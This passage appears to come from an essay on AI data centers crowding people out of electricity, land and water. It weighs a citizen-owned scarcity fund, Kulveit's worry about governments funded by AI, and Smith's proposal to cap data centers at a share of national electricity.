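Suppose 1,000 households use 12,000 MWh a year, and a data center uses the same amount. A shortage raises the price by $50 per MWh, so the households pay $600,000 more in total, and so does the data center. If a private company keeps the extra $1.2 million, each household loses $600. If the households own the scarce resource through a fund, each receives $1,200 and ends up $600 better off.

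The fund can share only the extra profit from scarcity. If the price rises because turbines or fuel cost more, the extra money pays for them and there is nothing to distribute. A tax on AI companies' profits could still help people pay their bills.

A more serious objection, from Kulveit and colleagues, is that governments educate people and listen to them partly because they depend on their work and taxes. A government that lived on taxes from AI would have less reason to do either. The evidence from oil-rich countries is mixed. Norway uses its oil wealth to pay for generous public services, while a small circle around Equatorial Guinea's president has kept much of that country's. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests setting up such a fund while voters still have power.

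### Reserving energy and land

Smith told Newman that a limit on data centers' electricity would be the "one simple super-regulation" needed to stop AI from crowding people out. It would limit AI without limiting people, as a shortage of chips does now.

One of Smith's examples, the Colorado River, suggests that such a law could work. Farms take most of the river's water, and households sometimes run short. Smith attributes this to market forces favoring rich people far away, but old legal rights explain the farms' share better, since cities often pay far more for water than farmers do. Those rights have kept much of the water from the highest bidder for about a century. They have also kept it in low-value uses, which is a risk with any permanent reservation.

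A limit on data centers wouldn't cover the robots, mines and chip factories that an automated economy would also need, and in Critch's story such industries use up the land and water. It also wouldn't guarantee good wages, because more efficient chips could do more work with the same electricity. Reserving electricity only for homes wouldn't be enough, since people also depend on the energy that farms, hospitals and factories use.

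A country can protect its own electricity supply fairly well, because little electricity crosses oceans. It has less control over the prices of food and natural gas, which AI companies elsewhere could bid up on world markets. Countries might also hesitate to limit AI while their rivals expand, much as the boards in Critch's story fail to agree on restraint.

Governments could adopt a limit now that is loose enough to allow all the growth projected through 2030. A cap of 20% of American electricity, for example, would be above the highest share that either EPRI or the Berkeley researchers project for data centers that year. The cap would test the industry's political power only when data centers approached it and their owners asked the government to raise it.
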